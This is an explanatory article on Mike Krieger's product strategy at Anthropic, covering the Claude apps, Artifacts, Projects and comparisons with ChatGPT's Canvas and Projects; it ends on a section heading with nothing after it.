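# Mike Krieger's strategy for the Claude app: Artifacts, Projects and the choice of work over the mass market

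## Krieger's appointment and the Claude app on phones and computers

Mike Krieger, a software engineer who co-founded the photo-sharing app Instagram, was chief product officer of the AI company Anthropic from May 2024 to January 2026. He ran the products that Anthropic builds on its Claude models, including the Claude app, a chat program that competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT. ChatGPT had far more users, and Krieger chose to build Claude mainly for people at work. His approach is clearest in the app itself, on phones and computers, and in two features that Anthropic added in June 2024. Artifacts opens what Claude makes in a separate window, and Projects stores documents and instructions for reuse.

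Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela founded Anthropic in 2021 with other former OpenAI employees. Dario had left OpenAI because he wanted to build a model that people could trust more, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). By the spring of 2024, Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, much as Microsoft had backed OpenAI.

Both firms' chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to write a fitting continuation of whatever a user types. A model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. Anthropic was then advertising a window of 200,000 tokens, enough for a long contract and a conversation about it.

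Claude is the name of both the models and the app. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic introduces Team subscription tier for Claude 3, iOS app* (2024), the models on sale that May were the Claude 3 family, which had come out in March in three sizes, with Opus the most capable. Customers could use them in the Claude app or through an API, a paid connection that lets other companies build the models into their own software.

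Anthropic announced Krieger's appointment on 15 May 2024. He was to oversee all its product work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Adds Instagram Co-Founder Mike Krieger as Chief Product Officer*, drawing on the company's release, reported that Anthropic wanted to offer more products for businesses and bring Claude to a wider audience. Those aims compete for the same engineers, and there were early hints that business would take priority. In a statement printed by BGR, Amodei welcomed new ways for people to interact with Claude, "particularly in the workplace". The Verge's *Instagram’s co-founder is Anthropic’s new chief product officer* (2024) suggested that the job might at first focus on business uses.

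Krieger's experience was in apps for a wide audience. He had been chief technology officer of Instagram, which grew to more than 450 engineers and more than a billion users. Facebook bought the company for $1 billion in 2012, and he left in 2018. He and Kevin Systrom, his Instagram co-founder, then built Artifact, a news app that used machine learning to choose stories (it is unrelated to Claude's later Artifacts feature). The app had devoted readers but too few of them, so the pair shut it down in early 2024 and sold the technology to Yahoo.

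Anthropic was short of people who knew how to make products. In *Anthropic’s Mike Krieger wants to build AI products* (2024), a September interview for The Verge's Decoder podcast, Krieger recalled finding an excellent research team and a product effort that had barely begun. He compared the company to a crab with one enormous claw, research, and one very small one, product. None of the seven founders came from product, and Daniela Amodei, the president, told him he felt like the missing eighth. Product and engineering had only about 30 people when he arrived, according to Alex Heath's article in Sources, *Anthropic's hunt to find the next Claude Code*. By the time of the Decoder interview, the product side had just passed 100 people, in a company of more than 700.

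He remained chief product officer until January 2026. On the 13th of that month, Anthropic's *Introducing Labs* announced that he was moving to Labs, the group that builds experimental products, and that Ami Vora would lead the product organisation. Krieger had told Daniela Amodei the previous autumn that he wanted to leave and start another company, Sources reported, but he stayed to run the new Labs.

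### The iPhone app and its debut

Anthropic released its first phone app on Apple's App Store on 1 May 2024, two weeks before Krieger's appointment and long after several rivals had released theirs. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Team plan and iOS app*, the app was free to download on every plan, synced chats with the website, and accepted photos and files for Claude to analyse.

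The same announcement led with a Team plan for companies, at $30 per person per month with a minimum of five seats, which included more usage and tools for managing members and billing. Even the App Store listing, which iClarified reproduced, advertised "faster deep work", "less busy work", and help with drafting emails and summarising meetings. The emphasis on work was already there when Krieger arrived, so he shouldn't be credited with it or blamed for how the launch went.

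Claude's iPhone app had a weak launch compared with ChatGPT's. TechCrunch's *Anthropic's Claude sees tepid reception on iOS compared with ChatGPT's debut* (2024) reported 157,000 downloads worldwide in the first week. ChatGPT's iPhone app had drawn 480,000 installs in five days in the United States alone a year earlier. Both numbers are estimates from Appfigures, a firm that tracks app stores. These totals understate the gap, because Claude's covers more countries and two more days. Only about half of Claude's downloads were American, so it averaged roughly 11,000 a day in the US, compared with 96,000 for ChatGPT. Claude peaked at No. 55 among free iPhone apps in the US, and within a week its daily downloads had dropped from five digits to four.

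Claude trailed ChatGPT by more in revenue than in downloads. Appfigures' *Competing with ChatGPT on Mobile is Harder Than Anthropic Thought* compares the first eleven days of each app. Claude had 183,000 downloads and $31,000 in net revenue, while ChatGPT had 1.6 million downloads and $558,000. That is about 17 cents per download for Claude and 35 cents for ChatGPT. These figures offer little evidence that Claude's phone users were fewer but keener, although App Store revenue leaves out people who subscribed on the website and only signed in on their phones.

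Appfigures blamed the weak start on a name that few people outside tech knew, a store listing that barely explained what the app was for, and a design that copied ChatGPT's faults. TechCrunch pointed to the competition, which had grown since ChatGPT's debut. The limits on free use may also have contributed. On launch day the programmer Simon Willison (2024) sent two prompts and learned that he had three left until the limit reset in five hours. Someone trying a chatbot for the first time could use up that allowance in a few minutes.

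### Android, desktop and the first million dollars

The Android version was the first of the app launches under Krieger. Anthropic's *Claude Android app* (2024) dates it to 16 July and describes it as working like the iPhone version, with shared chat history, photo analysis and translation. Free users also had access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's most powerful model. The suggested uses for travellers included work, such as analysing a contract or drafting a business proposal between meetings, and personal tasks, such as translating a menu or looking for gift ideas.

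Anthropic released Claude programs for Mac and Windows on 31 October 2024, the date of the company's post that TestingCatalog reproduced. The pitch was narrower this time, with the launch text in iClarified's *Claude AI App Now Available for Mac* (2024) offering a partner "designed for deep work". Roth (2024), in The Verge's *Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot now has a desktop app*, found the program little different from the website, though easier to open. It was a public beta for free and paying users, with a keyboard shortcut that opened Claude from anywhere on the computer, as McKay noted in *Claude Desktop App Now Available for Mac and Windows*. It did not include "computer use", which Anthropic had released as a test version a week earlier and which lets a Claude model look at a screen, move the cursor and type. Anthropic was late again, as ChatGPT already had a desktop program and Microsoft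 had built its assistant, Copilot, into Windows 11.

Ariel (2024), in Appfigures' *Claude is Having a Hard Time Chasing ChatGPT*, estimated in August that the Claude app had just passed its first $1 million in gross revenue, 16 weeks after release. ChatGPT had taken three weeks, ChatOn (which adds ready-made prompts to ChatGPT's technology) 11, Copilot 19 and the AI search engine Perplexity 22. Claude's pace was a respectable third of the five, but its subscriber numbers were weaker. By the same estimate, about 25,000 people were paying for Claude, while ChatGPT had added 291,000 paying subscribers in July alone.

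Ariel advised Anthropic to promote the phone app seriously and to give it simple, actionable features that a mass audience could use, like those in ChatOn. Ariel argued that few people would leave ChatGPT just for a better model.

### Krieger's case against competing with the built-in assistant

Krieger described a different approach in an interview on The Verge's Decoder a few weeks later. The host noted that Google was putting its Gemini assistant on its own phones, that Apple was doing the same with Apple Intelligence, and that free software that comes with an operating system tends to succeed. The host then asked how Anthropic would get around that.

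Krieger mostly accepted the premise. He said an independent company would struggle to displace the built-in assistant, even with a model that was better at a particular task, because people value what takes one click. He had heard startups propose to become the first app people turn to by using the iPhone's Action Button, a key that users can assign to an app, but he did not believe in that approach.

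Work software has competed better against default apps. Apple supplies its own word processor, Pages, yet Google Docs and Notion are widely used because each supports a particular way of working in depth. Krieger therefore wanted Claude to be close to people's work, with the phone app as a "companion" that was useful without being built into the device. A small company could stand out by working across different makers' devices, offering a deeper experience or a new way of getting work done, or taking on tailored work that bigger firms avoid because it does not seem to scale.

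His precedent was Instagram, which never tried to replace the phone's camera. People turned to it once they had decided to do something new with a photo. They could take pictures in the app, but by the end, Krieger said, about 85 percent of photos came from the phone's library and 15 percent from the app's camera.

The comparison with Instagram fits the work side of the plan. Instagram could build on the phone's default camera because the phone let it read the photo library. For Claude, the equivalent of that library is a person's documents, messages and code, so much depends on how easily the model can get them. But the comparison is an odd reason to stay out of the mass market, because Instagram became one of the biggest mass-market phone apps ever made without replacing the default camera.

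The host asked Krieger whether consumer AI products could be worth $7 billion, roughly what Anthropic had raised in the past year, without being built into a phone. Krieger said he had to believe so, and that ChatGPT was regularly second when he opened the App Store. He could imagine large businesses that combined language models with shopping, recommendations or dating, but he ruled out an improved Siri.

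That leaves a much narrower claim than the one he started with. ChatGPT, like Claude, started on phones as a download from a company that makes no phones. Apple later picked OpenAI as a partner for Apple Intelligence, but ChatGPT had quickly earned its first million dollars the year before, so built-in assistants can't explain why Claude trailed it. Ariel's explanation is more convincing. It says that ChatGPT came first, got enormous publicity and then also paid for advertising. That is a serious obstacle, but it differs from a default setting, and promotion and easier features might have reduced it.

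Krieger's general remarks on strategy in the same Verge interview offer a better reason for restraint. Anthropic didn't have the biggest team, the most used chat program or the most used model, so it had to choose where to compete, and he thought a real choice ought to hurt. He also hoped to avoid doubling the product staff. A group of about 100 people that chased ChatGPT's audience while also building for companies would probably have done both badly. This argument depends on Anthropic's size in 2024 and could stop applying as the company grew. Krieger was still making the same choice in March 2025, when he said in The Verge's *Anthropic’s plan to win the AI race* that the "critical path" did not run through mass-market adoption for the time being. A year later, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was No. 1 in the App Store, ahead of ChatGPT.

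The phone app took a while to become very useful for work. In 2024 it was essentially the website on a smaller screen. Anthropic's *Release notes* show that this changed in late 2025, when paying users could have Claude create spreadsheets, slide decks and documents from a phone. In September 2025 the app also began to draft calendar entries and, on iPhones, to manage reminders. These are typical tasks for a phone assistant, but Claude did them through the phone's existing apps rather than replacing them.

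The larger step was Cowork, which lets Claude carry out longer office tasks using the files on a person's computer. Anthropic released it in the Mac desktop app on 12 January 2026, the day before it announced Krieger's move to Labs. In March, when Vora was running product, subscribers began to direct Cowork tasks on their computers from their phones. In July Anthropic started to bring Cowork itself to the web and to phones. These sessions run remotely, so a task continues after the user closes their laptop.

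## Artifacts: a separate window for what Claude makes

Artifacts changed the chat itself, whereas the phone and desktop apps mostly brought it to new devices. Anthropic released it as a preview on the website on 20 June 2024, alongside a new model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a user asked for a program, a document or a web design, the result opened in a window beside the conversation, and the user could watch it change as they asked for revisions. Anthropic described this as Claude's move from chatbot to "collaborative work environment".

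Before Artifacts, Claude printed the code for a web page in the middle of the chat, according to Neowin's *Artifacts are now generally available in Claude.ai*. To see the page, the user had to copy the code into a text editor and open it in a new browser tab, and repeat this after every change.

Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of developer relations, explained the reasoning the following week in a talk, *What's new from Anthropic and what's next* (2024). He described factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old floor plan. They gained little until someone rearranged the floor around small electric tools. Albert thought most AI products were still at the first stage, with a model added to a design that predated it. Artifacts arranged the screen around what the model produced. Competitors could easily copy such an obvious idea, which Albert said had been hidden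 in plain sight for more than a year and a half.

The new model also mattered, because Artifacts is of little use if the code Claude writes fails. In Anthropic's internal test of fixing and extending software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64 percent of the problems, compared with 38 percent for Claude 3 Opus. It also ran twice as fast as Opus.

### From a request to a playable game

In July 2024 someone posting as "moz" used Artifacts to make Flappy Chicken, a small browser game that Rascher included in a marketing newsletter. The player steers between pipes and earns a title based on the score, with the highest for 100 or more. The maker warned that the game was harder on a phone for some reason.

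To make a game like this, the user describes it in plain language in the chat, and Claude decides whether its answer belongs in the window. According to Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them?*, the content should be self-contained, typically longer than 15 lines, and something the user is likely to edit or return to. A game easily meets these criteria, while a two-line formula stays in the chat. The criteria have hardly changed since 2024.

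The model writes the game as web page code. At first it put special tags around the code, and the app moved whatever was between them into the window. Ghodrati, a developer who inspected the data that the browser was sending, later found that Anthropic had replaced the tags with a tool that the model calls much as it calls web search. Either way, the user sees the conversation on the left and the game on the right.

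Learn Prompting's *Are Claude Artifacts Worth Using?* explained two ways to revise an artifact. A user can ask for a general change in the chat, or switch to the code, select particular lines and have Claude improve or explain them. Tom's Guide's *Claude Artifacts is the greatest innovation in AI this year* described using this process on an election simulator, then copying the finished code into a separate editor to keep.

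But Claude could not see the game running. Willison (2025) noted in *Build and share AI-powered apps with Claude* that error messages did not automatically go back to the model, so the user had to report what had gone wrong. Anthropic has since added a button that copies error details into a new message.

The last step is to press "Publish", which creates a link. Anyone with the link can play the game in a browser without opening Claude, and the conversation that produced it stays private, DailyAI reported. A "Remix" button let other people start a new chat with the game and change it. Anthropic added both features on 9 July, according to *Claude* (Willison, 2024). That was 19 days after the preview and two days before the post about Flappy Chicken.

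### The prototype and Krieger's arrival

Artifacts began as a rough prototype that someone showed at "WIP Wednesdays", an internal session for work in progress. Orosz tells the story in *How Anthropic built Artifacts* (August 2024), an article based on interviews with five members of Anthropic. The prototype used Streamlit, a toolkit for quickly turning a Python program into a simple web page. Once the team was behind the idea, it built a sturdier version with standard web tools, using Claude to speed up the work. According to Hancock's outline of the article, which has the same title, the team was tiny, and even its engineers did not expect the feature to do so well.

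Artifacts took three months to go from first demo to production launch, according to Bits and Bobs' *Artifacts were a low-hanging fruit made possible by LLMs* (2024). Counting back from the June preview puts the demo around 20 March, eight weeks before Anthropic announced Krieger's appointment. He was there for roughly the last five weeks. Even if "launch" means the general release in late August, the demo would fall in late May, when he had barely started.

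So Krieger did not originate Artifacts, but he can take some credit for how Anthropic released it, opened it to sharing and developed it afterwards. He told The Verge that the company had set up a Labs team right after he joined, to put designers and engineers beside researchers and start prototyping before the research was finished. Artifacts had already grown out of a quick prototype, and Labs looks like an attempt to make that happen more often.

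### Running code that nobody has checked

The hardest part of the project was finding a safe place to run the code, according to Willison's 2024 summary of the Orosz article. An interactive artifact is a program that probably nobody has reviewed, and it runs in a browser where the user is signed in to Claude. If it ran as part of the Claude page, a faulty or malicious script might read the user's chats or take actions through their account. Publishing artifacts adds to the risk because the code may then come from a stranger.

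Anthropic's first protection is an iframe, a web page inside another page. The iframe is "sandboxed", meaning the browser blocks many things an ordinary page can do. The browser also runs it in a separate process from the main Claude page, so the two do not share memory. A script in Flappy Chicken can draw pipes and count points in its own frame, but it can't access the conversation beside it.

The second protection is a content security policy, a set of rules sent with a web page that lists where the page may load code from and which outside services it may contact. The browser blocks everything else. Artifacts could load most of the code libraries on cdnjs, a public collection, so Claude did not have to write every component itself. Artifacts could not contact outside services, which made it much harder for a malicious script to send a user's data away.

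The restrictions also kept artifacts from using the browser's storage, so a game like Flappy Chicken had no simple way to remember a high score between visits. In September 2024, Bits and Bobs listed the inability to store data safely among the feature's main limits. Artifacts also couldn't use a language model, and users couldn't combine several artifacts into something more complex.

### The week and a half before sharing

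None of this stops a published page from carrying a scam or abuse. A fake bank login page can run safely in a browser and still deceive people. Once people could publish artifacts, Anthropic also needed a way to deal with the content of those pages.

Krieger called Artifacts the first Anthropic product with "any amount of social thing at all", and he was familiar with the problems of social features from his years at Instagram. He told The Verge that he was eager to release sharing until the team began asking whether people had usernames and how anyone would report a bad page. Sharing would have launched around the end of June, but Anthropic delayed it by a week and a half to build reporting, moderation and a process for taking pages down. It also had to decide how far a shared artifact could spread and how the rules would differ for company teams and individuals.

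These controls are the last of three layers Krieger described. The first is training, which shapes what Claude is willing to produce, and the second is the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. The trust and safety team deals with what gets past both. The team's head called this layering the Swiss cheese method, because each slice has holes but a stack of slices stops most things.

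The delay is modest evidence that safety outweighed speed. Krieger's instinct was to move fast. He believed that shipping features a week earlier had been "existential" for Instagram, but at Anthropic he accepted a longer wait. However, the wait did little harm, since users already had the preview and ChatGPT had no equivalent. A report button and a takedown process are also normal for any site that hosts other people's work, and Krieger called this a very common problem. A delay that let a competitor get ahead would be stronger evidence of Anthropic's priorities.

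Safety checks did not always delay releases. In Krieger's second week, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a temporary version that researchers had altered internally so that it related everything to the San Francisco bridge. It went from a Slack suggestion to the public website in about 24 hours, including safety tests. Because the bridge is associated with suicide, the team checked that the model would not steer anyone towards it. Krieger said the evaluation could be quick because this was a variation on an existing model, and that new models take longer.

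### General release and the count of artifacts

Anthropic made Artifacts available to everyone on the Free, Pro and Team plans on 27 August 2024, and brought it to the iPhone and Android apps. Until then, people had to switch it on in a menu, as VentureBeat pointed out. Even so, users had created tens of millions of artifacts in under ten weeks, according to Anthropic's *Artifacts are now generally available*.

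The examples in that announcement were all from work. Developers could draw diagrams of their software, product managers could test interactive prototypes, and sales teams could chart their expected deals. The games and quizzes people were sharing in July did not appear. The emphasis fits Krieger's preference for work, although the feature was free and worked just as well for making a child's quiz.

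"Millions of users" had made more than half a billion artifacts by June 2025, according to Anthropic's *Turn ideas into interactive AI-powered apps* (2025). If that means fewer than ten million people, they averaged more than 50 artifacts each, which would suggest that many came back often. But the total includes drafts that people glanced at once, because Claude opens the window on its own whenever an answer seems long and self-contained enough. It also doesn't measure how many artifacts people kept, shared or used at work.

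### Canvas and the case for training the model

OpenAI released Canvas, ChatGPT's own side window for writing and code, on 3 October 2024, 15 weeks after the Artifacts preview. Canvas began as a test version for paying users, and OpenAI opened it to everyone on 10 December. At first, Canvas was better for editing, because people could type directly into the text and use shortcuts to change its length or reading level, while Artifacts was better for running a web page or game and sharing it. From January 2025 Canvas could also display working web pages, and after that a side window was no longer a good reason to choose Claude over ChatGPT.

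Krieger's answer was to work on the model as well as the window. In *Mike Krieger*, a June 2025 episode of Lenny's Podcast, he argued that Anthropic should make things that outsiders couldn't build with its off-the-shelf models alone. His example was the version of Artifacts that came with the Claude 4 models. Anthropic had paired product staff with a post-training team, which works on the later stage of training in which a model learns particular skills and behaviour. Together they changed how Artifacts looked and what Claude could do with it. Krieger said that prompting an existing model a little was "just not enough".

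Training would plausibly help because the model has to judge when to open the window and write code that works inside a restricted frame. Instructions can explain the rules for both, but training can make a model follow them more reliably. Krieger gave no figures, and Claude 4 was a stronger model in general, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the pairing.

OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o to use its own window, Canvas, teaching it when to open the editor and when to change a passage rather than rewrite the whole text. This supports Krieger's view that training matters, but weakens the idea that training would set Claude apart, at least from a rival that makes its own models.

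Ordinary interface design also mattered. When Anthropic replaced the button for copying an artifact with one for exporting it, people wrote in to ask how to copy, though the option had only moved into a drop-down menu.

### Apps with Claude inside

On 25 June 2025 Anthropic let artifacts send requests to Claude while they ran, which removed one of the limits that Bits and Bobs had listed. Users could already ask for flashcards on a single topic. Now they could ask for an app in which other people chose the topic and Claude wrote the cards. Ars Technica's *Anthropic summons the spirit of Flash games for the AI age* described a simple game in which the player walked around an office and chatted with simulated members of the magazine's staff.

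The change was technically small. Willison explained that Anthropic had added one command, which sends text to Claude and returns the reply. He was amused that it was presented as a major launch. The command let code inside the sandbox reach Claude but gave it no other outside access.

Anthropic also had to decide who would pay for the requests. Each person who uses such an app signs in to their own Claude account, and the requests count against that account's limits, so the maker pays nothing however many people use it. A popular app could also bring Anthropic new users, since people need a Claude account to get the full experience.

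In October 2025 Anthropic added lasting storage to artifacts, along with support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), its open standard for connecting AI models to outside data and tools. An artifact could now store journal entries or high scores, and read from services such as a calendar. On its help page, Anthropic warns people to check whether an artifact's storage is personal or shared before entering anything sensitive.

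### Designs, slides and documents in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic added artifacts to Claude Code, its tool for writing and changing software with little supervision. An engineer investigating a fault can have Claude Code publish a page that shows a timeline and a chart of errors and updates as the work goes on. Anthropic's *Claude Code now supports artifacts* says that only members of the same organisation can open these pages and that nobody can make them public. This restriction avoids much of the moderation problem that delayed sharing in 2024.

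Claude Design, which Anthropic released on 17 April 2026, brought the layout of a conversation beside a work surface to professional software. It makes mockups, prototypes, slides and one-page documents. Carey, in *Designing with Claude*, said it took about ten weeks from idea to launch, again with a small team, three people for most of that time. Work began around early February, after Krieger had moved to Labs, the group that built it. He ran the group, but his own project there was on agents that work for long periods.

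Krieger described the pattern to Sources as "agent plus canvas", with Claude Design as the first example. He abruptly left the board of Figma, which makes design software, around the time Claude Design launched. Figma's shares fell, and many people concluded that Anthropic intended to compete with every kind of software. Krieger argued that Claude Design was for people like him who are not designers, while Figma was for more polished work and collaboration. That distinction may not last, because Claude can now use a company's "design system" (its shared colours, fonts and components) in its designs, according to Anthropic's help page.

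On 16 September 2026 Anthropic brought designs, slide decks and documents into every conversation, including on the free plan. Users can edit them directly, as Canvas users could with text in 2024, and export them to programs such as PowerPoint and Word. Anthropic now calls artifacts made in chats before that date "legacy", though they still work. By November paying customers also had templates for spreadsheets, whiteboards and data dashboards, and those on company plans had one for animation.

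## Projects: stored documents and instructions

In early 2024, anyone who used Claude for work had to give it the same background again in every new chat. Someone writing a proposal, for example, would upload the house style guide and last year's proposal and explain who the client was each time. Anthropic released Projects on 25 June 2024, five days after the Artifacts preview, to reduce this repetition. Its launch post, *Collaborate with Claude on Projects* (2024), called the repetition the "cold start problem".

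In his September interview with The Verge, Krieger called Claude "a very intelligent amnesiac" that had to ask at the start of each conversation who the user was and what they had worked on before. Projects had been out for more than two months by then. A project kept the user's documents, but a new chat still started without the earlier conversations.

Projects came out less than six weeks after Anthropic announced Krieger's appointment, and Scott White, a product lead, explained it to VentureBeat (Nuñez, 2024, *How Anthropic’s ‘Projects’ and new sharing features are revolutionizing AI teamwork*). So Krieger probably had little to do with the original design, and his later comments on context and memory are better evidence of his own thinking.

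### What a new chat starts with

At first, Projects was available only on the paid Pro and Team plans. Users could upload documents to a project's "knowledge base" and write instructions, such as to use a formal tone or to answer as someone in a particular job would. The app gave the model these documents and instructions in every chat started in that project. Anthropic suggested using Projects to write emails in the marketing team's style or database queries like a data analyst's.

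Claude reads a project's documents afresh each time, as part of the same text as the user's question. The model doesn't change, so ITPro's *Anthropic’s new ‘Projects’ feature looks to supercharge team collaboration with Claude AI* is a little misleading in describing this as teaching Claude on corporate data. Anthropic also promised not to train on the documents without explicit consent.

People on the Team plan could also share snapshots of their best chats with colleagues in a feed, but sharing a chat did not make Claude use it in other chats. According to Anthropic's *How can I create and manage projects?*, context still passes between chats in a project only if someone adds it to the knowledge base.

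The launch post quoted a customer, the consultancy North Highland, saying Claude had made some writing and analysis up to five times faster and turned two weeks of work into minutes. These claims conflict, since a fivefold gain would cut ten working days to two. The customer was also praising the Team plan in general, so the quotation isn't evidence about Projects.

### Fitting 693 kilobytes into the window

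Each project could hold up to 200,000 tokens, Claude's entire context window, which Anthropic equated with a 500-page book. *Claude Projects* (Willison, 2024) describes a launch-day test of this capacity using all the documentation for Datasette, Willison's open-source tool for exploring data. The app showed that the 693 kilobytes of files took up 63 percent of the space.

If the meter measured the full window, the documentation took up about 126,000 tokens, or 315 pages by Anthropic's measure. That left 74,000 tokens, or about 185 pages, for the conversation and other documents, which was too little for a second manual of the same size. The window could hold about 1.1 megabytes of this kind of text, which is plenty for one software tool's documentation but far too little for a company's shared drive.

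Loading everything is also expensive, because the model has to take the documents into account for every reply. API prices, which developers pay by the token, give a rough idea of the cost. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context*, that later model cost $3 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. At that rate, having Claude read Willison's documentation would cost about 38 cents per question, or $7.56 for a 20-question chat, not counting the conversation or the replies.

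The alternative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the documents and gives the model only the passages that seem relevant. If it found 5,000 tokens, about 12 pages, for each question, the same 20 questions would cost 30 cents, one twenty-fifth as much. Prompt caching narrows the gap by reusing some of the work on text that hasn't changed since the previous message. People who use the Claude app pay a flat subscription instead of these amounts, but the computing still costs Anthropic money, which is one reason to limit their usage.

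A larger window doesn't solve this. Sonnet 4 eventually accepted prompts of up to a million tokens, but Anthropic doubled the input price for prompts above 200,000, so a full window would cost $6 per question.

The extra money buys completeness. Smith (2024) explained in *Claude Projects* that a model with whole documents in its working memory has every relevant detail available throughout the conversation. A search would probably find the name of one command if Willison asked for it. But if he asked where the documentation contradicted itself, there would be no obvious phrase to search for, and the two conflicting passages might be 200 pages apart.

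### The comparison with custom GPTs

Several writers thought Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI. The Decoder's *Anthropic finally brings some ChatGPT features to Claude* and Willison both likened Projects to custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and files. OpenAI had introduced custom GPTs in late 2023, so the critics were right about the basic idea of storing instructions and files together.

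According to Willison, a custom GPT accepted up to 20 files of up to 2 million tokens each, or 40 million tokens in total, which is 200 times the limit of a Claude project. Custom GPTs could also use "actions" to send requests to outside systems, and Projects had nothing similar.

OpenAI's extra capacity came from retrieval. Its software cut the files into pieces and searched them by meaning, but OpenAI did not document how this worked, which was Willison's big frustration. He preferred to know what text Claude was given, even though it was much less. That was a reasonable trade for someone with one manual or a dozen interview transcripts.

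Custom GPTs and Anthropic's Projects also suited different kinds of work. OpenAI's current help page, *Projects in ChatGPT*, describes a custom GPT as fixed material that an expert prepares for many people to reuse, such as a guide to staff benefits. Its example of a shared project is a quarterly plan to which a team keeps adding files and chats. Anthropic had designed Projects for work like the quarterly plan. A custom GPT could hold the plan's documents, but it wasn't a place for the team to keep its ongoing work.

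OpenAI evidently saw a gap there too, because it went on to build its own version.

### ChatGPT's own Projects

OpenAI launched Projects in ChatGPT on 13 December 2024, about 24 weeks after Anthropic launched its feature of the same name. According to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Projects, a new way to organize chats* (2024), users could keep chats, files and custom instructions together, and use web search and Canvas inside a project. Projects was first available on the web and in the Windows app to Plus, Pro and Team subscribers.

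Digital Trends (2024) wrote that OpenAI's projects feature worked the same way as Claude's. Thomas Dimson, who helped present the feature for OpenAI, called projects "smart folders". The following week, OpenAI (2024) reported in its education newsletter that one teacher, Jeremy Caplan, had set up a separate project for each of his courses.

In *ChatGPT Projects announced*, a Tom's Guide reviewer wrote that they had been waiting for ChatGPT to add this feature. They kept a dozen notes and files for a novel in Claude, where every new chat could use them, and said this was one of the main things that kept bringing them back. This is only one person's habit, but it shows how Projects could retain someone who also used ChatGPT. Anthropic could also easily lose that advantage, since OpenAI had now removed this reason to switch.

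OpenAI was slower to extend the feature. Free ChatGPT users got it in September 2025, with up to five files per project (Rowe, *OpenAI Makes Its ChatGPT Projects Tool Available for Free*, 2025). Teams could work together in a project from 25 September (OpenAI, *Projects*, 2025), 15 months after Claude's Team users began sharing chats in theirs.

### Krieger's formula and the answer Claude couldn't file

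In June 2025 Krieger told Lenny's Podcast that an AI product needed three things to be useful: the intelligence of the model, its context and memory, and the application and interface around it. He joked that he got to have fake equations as "the non-researcher in the room", and this one has no numbers or weights. It works better as a checklist for finding out why a capable model is giving poor help.

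Krieger's example was a question about Anthropic's product strategy. Without context, Claude might search the web and return what outsiders had written. With the right context, it could read the internal strategy documents, search Slack for current discussions and check related files in Google Drive. Krieger said this was "entirely the difference between a good answer and a bad answer". That is true of questions about a company's private plans, but a self-contained maths problem would gain little from a project's documents.

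Projects supplied some of this context, but only what a person had thought to upload, and an uploaded copy goes out of date when a colleague edits the original. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets Claude read the original instead. Krieger said the company built every connection from scratch until two engineers, Justin and David, suggested a common protocol. The owner of a service could then build one connection that worked with Claude and, eventually, with ChatGPT and Gemini.

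He said frankly that Anthropic was the challenger and that few companies would build a connection that worked only with Claude, so an open standard made commercial sense. But the standard gives competitors the same access to context. If ChatGPT can read the same Slack channels, Claude needs a better model or interface to stand out.

Krieger also described how his wife got some good output from Claude and asked it to add this to the project's knowledge, which it couldn't do. The model was intelligent enough to write something worth keeping, but the app gave it no way to save the text where it would be available in later chats.

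Krieger wanted to make projects, artifacts and the app's other parts available through MCP, so that Claude could write to them as well as read them. This would save people a lot of filing, but an error that Claude saved to a project could turn up in every later chat, so people would need to be able to see and remove what Claude had added.

### From stored files to work in parallel

Projects is now open to everyone, and free users can have up to five, according to Anthropic's *What are projects?*. On paid plans, Anthropic has also added retrieval, which Projects did not use in 2024. When a project's documents approach the context window's limit, Claude switches to searching them, which expands the project's capacity up to tenfold.

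tl;dv's *tl;dr on Claude Projects*, a hands-on test from July 2026 by a company that sells meeting-recording software, shows how much this has changed. The tester uploaded a file of about 125,000 tokens, almost exactly the size of Willison's documentation by the estimate above. It took up 11 percent of the project's capacity, compared with 63 percent for his. That implies room for about 1.1 million tokens, between five and six times the old limit.

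In one test, Claude began searching the file at once instead of reading it all, although the file would have fitted in a 200,000-token window. Claude found a planted fact every time, which the tester put down to asking for concrete details. Anthropic says retrieval maintains the quality of responses. That may well be true for specific questions like these, but the test provides little evidence about questions that depend on the whole document. Users have also lost some of the clarity Willison liked, because the app shows how full the project is but not how much Claude can read at once.

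Memory addresses more of Krieger's complaint about the amnesiac. Each project now has its own memory, and Claude combines it with what it remembers from chats outside projects but does not use the memory of other projects. Project memory is on by default for individual plans, and users can keep a project's memory fully separate. Anthropic still says that context does not pass between chats unless someone adds it to the knowledge base, so memory is presumably a set of saved notes rather than a full record of earlier conversations.

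ChatGPT's Projects now does much the same job, and the differences are mostly in the limits and settings:

| | Claude's Projects, standard version | ChatGPT's Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Free accounts | Up to five projects | Any number of projects, with five files in each |
| Sharing a project | Team and Enterprise plans only | Free and paid plans; free users can have five collaborators |
| Large collections | Search on paid plans, for up to ten times the capacity | Up to 40 files per project, depending on the plan |
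| Memory | Separate for each project, combined with general memory unless the user turns that off | General memory by default on most plans, or limited to the project |

ChatGPT also has a menu option for saving a reply to a project. This would have solved Krieger's wife's problem more simply than MCP, though the user still has to select the option.

Anthropic is now replacing the folder-like design. Its *Projects redesigned* (2026), published on 17 September, introduced a test version in Claude Code. In that version, a project is a single conversation. The user says what they need as it comes up, and Claude divides the work into parallel threads that run remotely and continue after the user closes their laptop. A "Library" collects the files Claude produces and those the user adds, so Claude's work no longer has to stay in the chat.

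The redesign also fits what Krieger told Sources earlier in 2026, after moving to Labs. He called the separation between the Claude app, Cowork and Claude Code "a broken abstraction we need to fix" and did not expect them to remain three products. Anthropic plans to bring the new Projects to ordinary chats and Cowork as well.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rebuilds Claude Projects So One Chat Runs Your Work* that Team and Enterprise customers got the test version of the rebuilt Projects on 30 November, and that Anthropic will switch it on automatically for eligible Team accounts on 9 December. Every thread starts with the project's files, instructions and memory. Anthropic warns that running several threads at once will use up a plan's allowance faster.

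## Why Krieger put work ahead of the mass market, and what followed

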